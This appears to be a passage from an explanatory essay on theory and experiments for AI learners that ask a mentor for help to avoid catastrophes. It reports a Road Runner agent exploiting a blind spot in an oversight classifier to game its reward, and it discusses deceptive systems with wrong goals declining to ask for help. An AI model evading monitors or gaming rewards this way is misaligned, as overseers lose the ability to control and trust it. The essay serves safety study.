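The left side compares the risks of two actions in situation x, the one the mentor would take there and the one the mentor would take in situation x′. These risks may differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the situations. Suppose the only relevant feature is the distance to a stopped lorry, and L is 0.001 per metre. If the mentor brakes at 40 metres, then braking at 42 metres is at most 0.2 percentage points riskier than whatever the mentor would do there.

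Some condition of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice caused a catastrophe, the learner would have to make no mistakes at all, and Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even on problems that are otherwise easy to learn.

### Why asking is not always enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with local generalisation, a learner's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than T. This means there are problems on which the mentor never causes a catastrophe but the learner almost certainly does.

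To construct one, let the input be a number between 0 and 1, and divide the range into f equal sections. The learner chooses between two actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. In each section, one action has no risk, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without breaking the local-generalisation condition. Advice about one section therefore gives no information about any other, and the learner has to guess wherever it hasn't asked.

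Suppose a car with L = 1 makes a million trips, asks 1,000 questions and faces 10,000 sections. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. A wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000, so the risks over all trips add up to about 11, and the chance of no catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

For this to work, the proof has to pick a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were only 1,000 sections, the car could ask about each of them. If there were a million, wrong actions would carry so little risk that the car would get through about 88% of the time.

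### When the learner can succeed

The construction needs a mentor whose policy may switch sides arbitrarily often. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by requiring the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, where mistakes are not catastrophic. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, and inputs are not too concentrated, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.
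- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when one policy in the class is always right. An opponent may then choose the inputs.

For example, the rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres", with c unknown, has a VC dimension of 1. But its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can keep halving the range in which c might lie and make the learner wrong each time.

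The algorithm combines Hedge, the weighting method from online learning, with a check for unfamiliar inputs:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give each policy the same weight.
2. In each round, ask the mentor with a small probability p, and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. If no question is due, pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight.
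3. Look up the stored inputs on which the mentor took the action that the chosen policy proposes. If none of them is within a set distance of the current input, ask the mentor and store the answer.
4. If one of them is close enough, take the proposed action.

On its own, Hedge could allow thousands of deaths. Here it only has to keep mistakes, meaning departures from the mentor's choice, fairly rare. The distance check limits the harm from each mistake, because the learner only takes actions that the mentor took in a similar situation. The total extra risk is then at most the number of mistakes times the extra risk of each.

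With one feature, L = 1, and constants and logarithms left out, the theorem gives:

| Planned trips | Questions | Mistakes | Extra risk per mistake | Total extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 (10%) | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 32 million (3%) | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The car makes more mistakes on the longer assignment, but each mistake is so much less dangerous that the total risk falls. For inputs with n features, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

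### Actions with lasting effects

This model scores the learner and the mentor on the same inputs, and the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. A real car's choices affect which situations it meets later, and it also has a task to complete. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to environments where some actions can't be undone and nobody resets the learner. Without help, no algorithm can reliably do well in such environments. For example, if one of two untried doors leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, the learner has no way to know which to open.

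The 2025 paper defines regret as the gap between the learner's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. A learner that goes through the wrong door therefore falls further behind in every later round. The proof splits regret into the loss from being in worse situations than the mentor and the loss from acting worse in them. It then shows that an algorithm's regret over T rounds is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe model. Since the regret in the catastrophe model shrinks towards zero, the average loss of reward per round does too.

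Avoiding catastrophe guarantees reward because the algorithm has to be safe under every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including the one used in the proof, which treats drifting away from the mentor's course as the catastrophe. A car that stays in its garage while its mentor makes deliveries avoids crashes, but it isn't safe under this payoff function.

*Learning When Not to Learn* shows how much a mentor contributes by studying a learner that can abstain but has no mentor. The learner starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs. The policy's reward can fall only gradually as inputs become less familiar, so a slightly unfamiliar input can do only limited harm. The paper proves that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is very unfamiliar, a learner cannot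 safely find out whether acting would be beneficial and may abstain forever from something harmless, whereas a learner with a mentor could ask.

### Bayesian learners that defer to a mentor

In earlier work, agents decided when to ask for help by tracking their beliefs about the world. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. The environment may contain traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward the agent can earn. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action.

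The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and works out the best action under it. It takes that action only if, under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded, the advisor might do the same. Otherwise it delegates the decision to the advisor. Since the advisor takes only safe actions, anything the advisor might do is safe.

With a planning horizon of a million steps, and ignoring constant factors, the agent delegates about 32 times and loses about 3% of the achievable reward. Both figures grow slightly faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. Unlike Plaut and colleagues' learner, this agent can eventually perform much better than its advisor, because it learns which of the safe actions is best. But Kosoy's result requires a finite number of situations as well as hypotheses, and a real car never sees exactly the same street scene twice.

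*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops both restrictions. Its agent considers the most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It is likely to defer to the mentor when the mentor's way of acting seems much more rewarding than that plan. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

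The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, subject to a limit on how hard E is to compute, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

Here w is the agent's initial belief in a model that matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as the agent takes that model seriously, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers. If w is one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 for a 99% guarantee. Nobody has to describe E, but the agent is equally wary of harmless novelties.

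Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proposed an agent that only imitates a mentor. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the mentor assigns to that action, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model says the mentor brakes with probability 70% and drives on with probability 30%, and another says 90% and 10%. The agent brakes with probability 70%, drives on with probability 10% and asks for help with probability 20%. They proved that an event that is sufficiently unlikely when the mentor acts stays unlikely when the agent acts.

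Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agency whose clients quit if their restaurant recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The paper's theoretical limit on querying is far looser. If all the models start out equally probable, the limit is about 10⁵⁰ for this example, which is too high to rule out anything in a run of this length. The proof also requires one of the models to be exactly right, which they say is infeasible in many real settings.

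Exact Bayesian calculation is also intractable except for simple sets of models. Plaut and colleagues avoid it by measuring distances, but their algorithm isn't practical either, because the finite list of policies can be enormous.

### Experiments with a person who blocks actions

Before any of these theorems, researchers had tried letting a person stop a learner's dangerous actions. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a program stored each dangerous combination of situation and action so that it could later block the same combination by itself. This is enough for a small number of combinations, but the program has to recognise new ones if there are infinitely many.

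In their Atari experiments, Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to take over from a human overseer. The person first watched every frame for about four and a half hours and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games without oversight, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

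The third game, Road Runner, was harder. Losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the level and earn more points. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that an early version of the classifier did not recognise deaths in the top right corner of the screen. The agent was in effect an adversary searching for the classifier's failures. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the classifier, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20. The final rate was one death in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 without oversight.

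Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophic action × catastrophic actions needed.

For Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophic actions took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds of a person's time, or a little over four hours. But once an agent has learned to avoid the danger, it attempts a catastrophic action only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days. A person therefore has to watch a safer agent for longer to get the examples the classifier needs. Letting the agent decide when to ask for help would avoid most of this watching, provided that it asks at the right moments.

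### Whether the mentor is good enough and fast enough

A guarantee that compares a learner with its mentor is only as good as the mentor. If a human driver would cause a catastrophe on one trip in a thousand, a learner that matches that driver would cause about a thousand catastrophes in a million trips. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is nearly always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

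A mentor has an easier task than Christiano's oracle in one respect. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out. For example, an analyst might approve a software update with a subtle back door, but an honest programmer would be unlikely to write one by accident. Having a mentor show the system what to do is therefore safer than having a person judge what it proposes, though it limits the system to roughly what people can do themselves.

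Advice from an unreliable expert can be worse than no advice. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated learners that trusted data from such an expert. When the expert made random mistakes, at worst the data didn't help. Data from an adversarial expert could lead the learner to wrong beliefs about its environment, and it did worse than a learner with no information.

Speed is a separate problem, because the theorems assume that the world waits for an answer. In the Pong experiment, a person who was already watching needed 0.8 seconds per frame, and in that time a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 21 metres. A remote driver who first has to look at the scene would need longer. The car could slow down whenever its uncertainty is high, but this doesn't help if the uncertainty rises only halfway round a blind corner. Asking for help suits software updates much better, because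 an update can usually wait for review.

### Whether the system asks at the right time

To know when to ask, the learner has to measure how similar its situation is to the nearest relevant example. It doesn't need to know L or understand why the situations are similar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* compares this ability to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. In a dim camera image, a crouching toddler may differ from a plastic bag by only a few pixels. A car that measures similarity by comparing pixels would treat the toddler as familiar and drive on without asking.

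A richer description of each situation could separate the two, but more features mean more unfamiliar combinations. In the 2025 algorithm, the share of rounds with a question falls only as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that gives:

| Features | Share of a million rounds with a question | Rounds until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
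| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

With two features, a fleet that makes a million trips a day would need more than 2,700 years to reach 1%. The paper calls its rates "only barely sublinear" when there are many features. It suggests giving the learner a set of examples before it starts, so it doesn't have to ask about every region of the space.

Trained networks often don't ask for help when they should. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) studied agents in CoinRun, a video game where agents are meant to collect a coin but tend to learn a different goal that coincides with it in training. Asking for help consistently improved the agents' performance, but methods that relied on an agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made mistakes. Trinh and Nguyen found signs that the agents didn't represent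 the coin internally at all, so they would have no reason to become uncertain when it was missing or moved.

The same problem applies to malign failures in general, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may not be uncertain about anything. If it is also deceptive, it may have a reason not to ask for help. The distance check offers some protection, as long as it runs outside the system and the system can't influence it. The system can then take only actions that the mentor took in similar situations, whatever its goal.

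This protection depends on having few possible actions. A car that can only brake, steer or drive on will soon have examples of each. But the maximum number of questions grows in proportion to the number of actions, and a system that writes software updates has astronomically many to choose from. The mentor would have written almost none of them, so the system would have to ask nearly every time.
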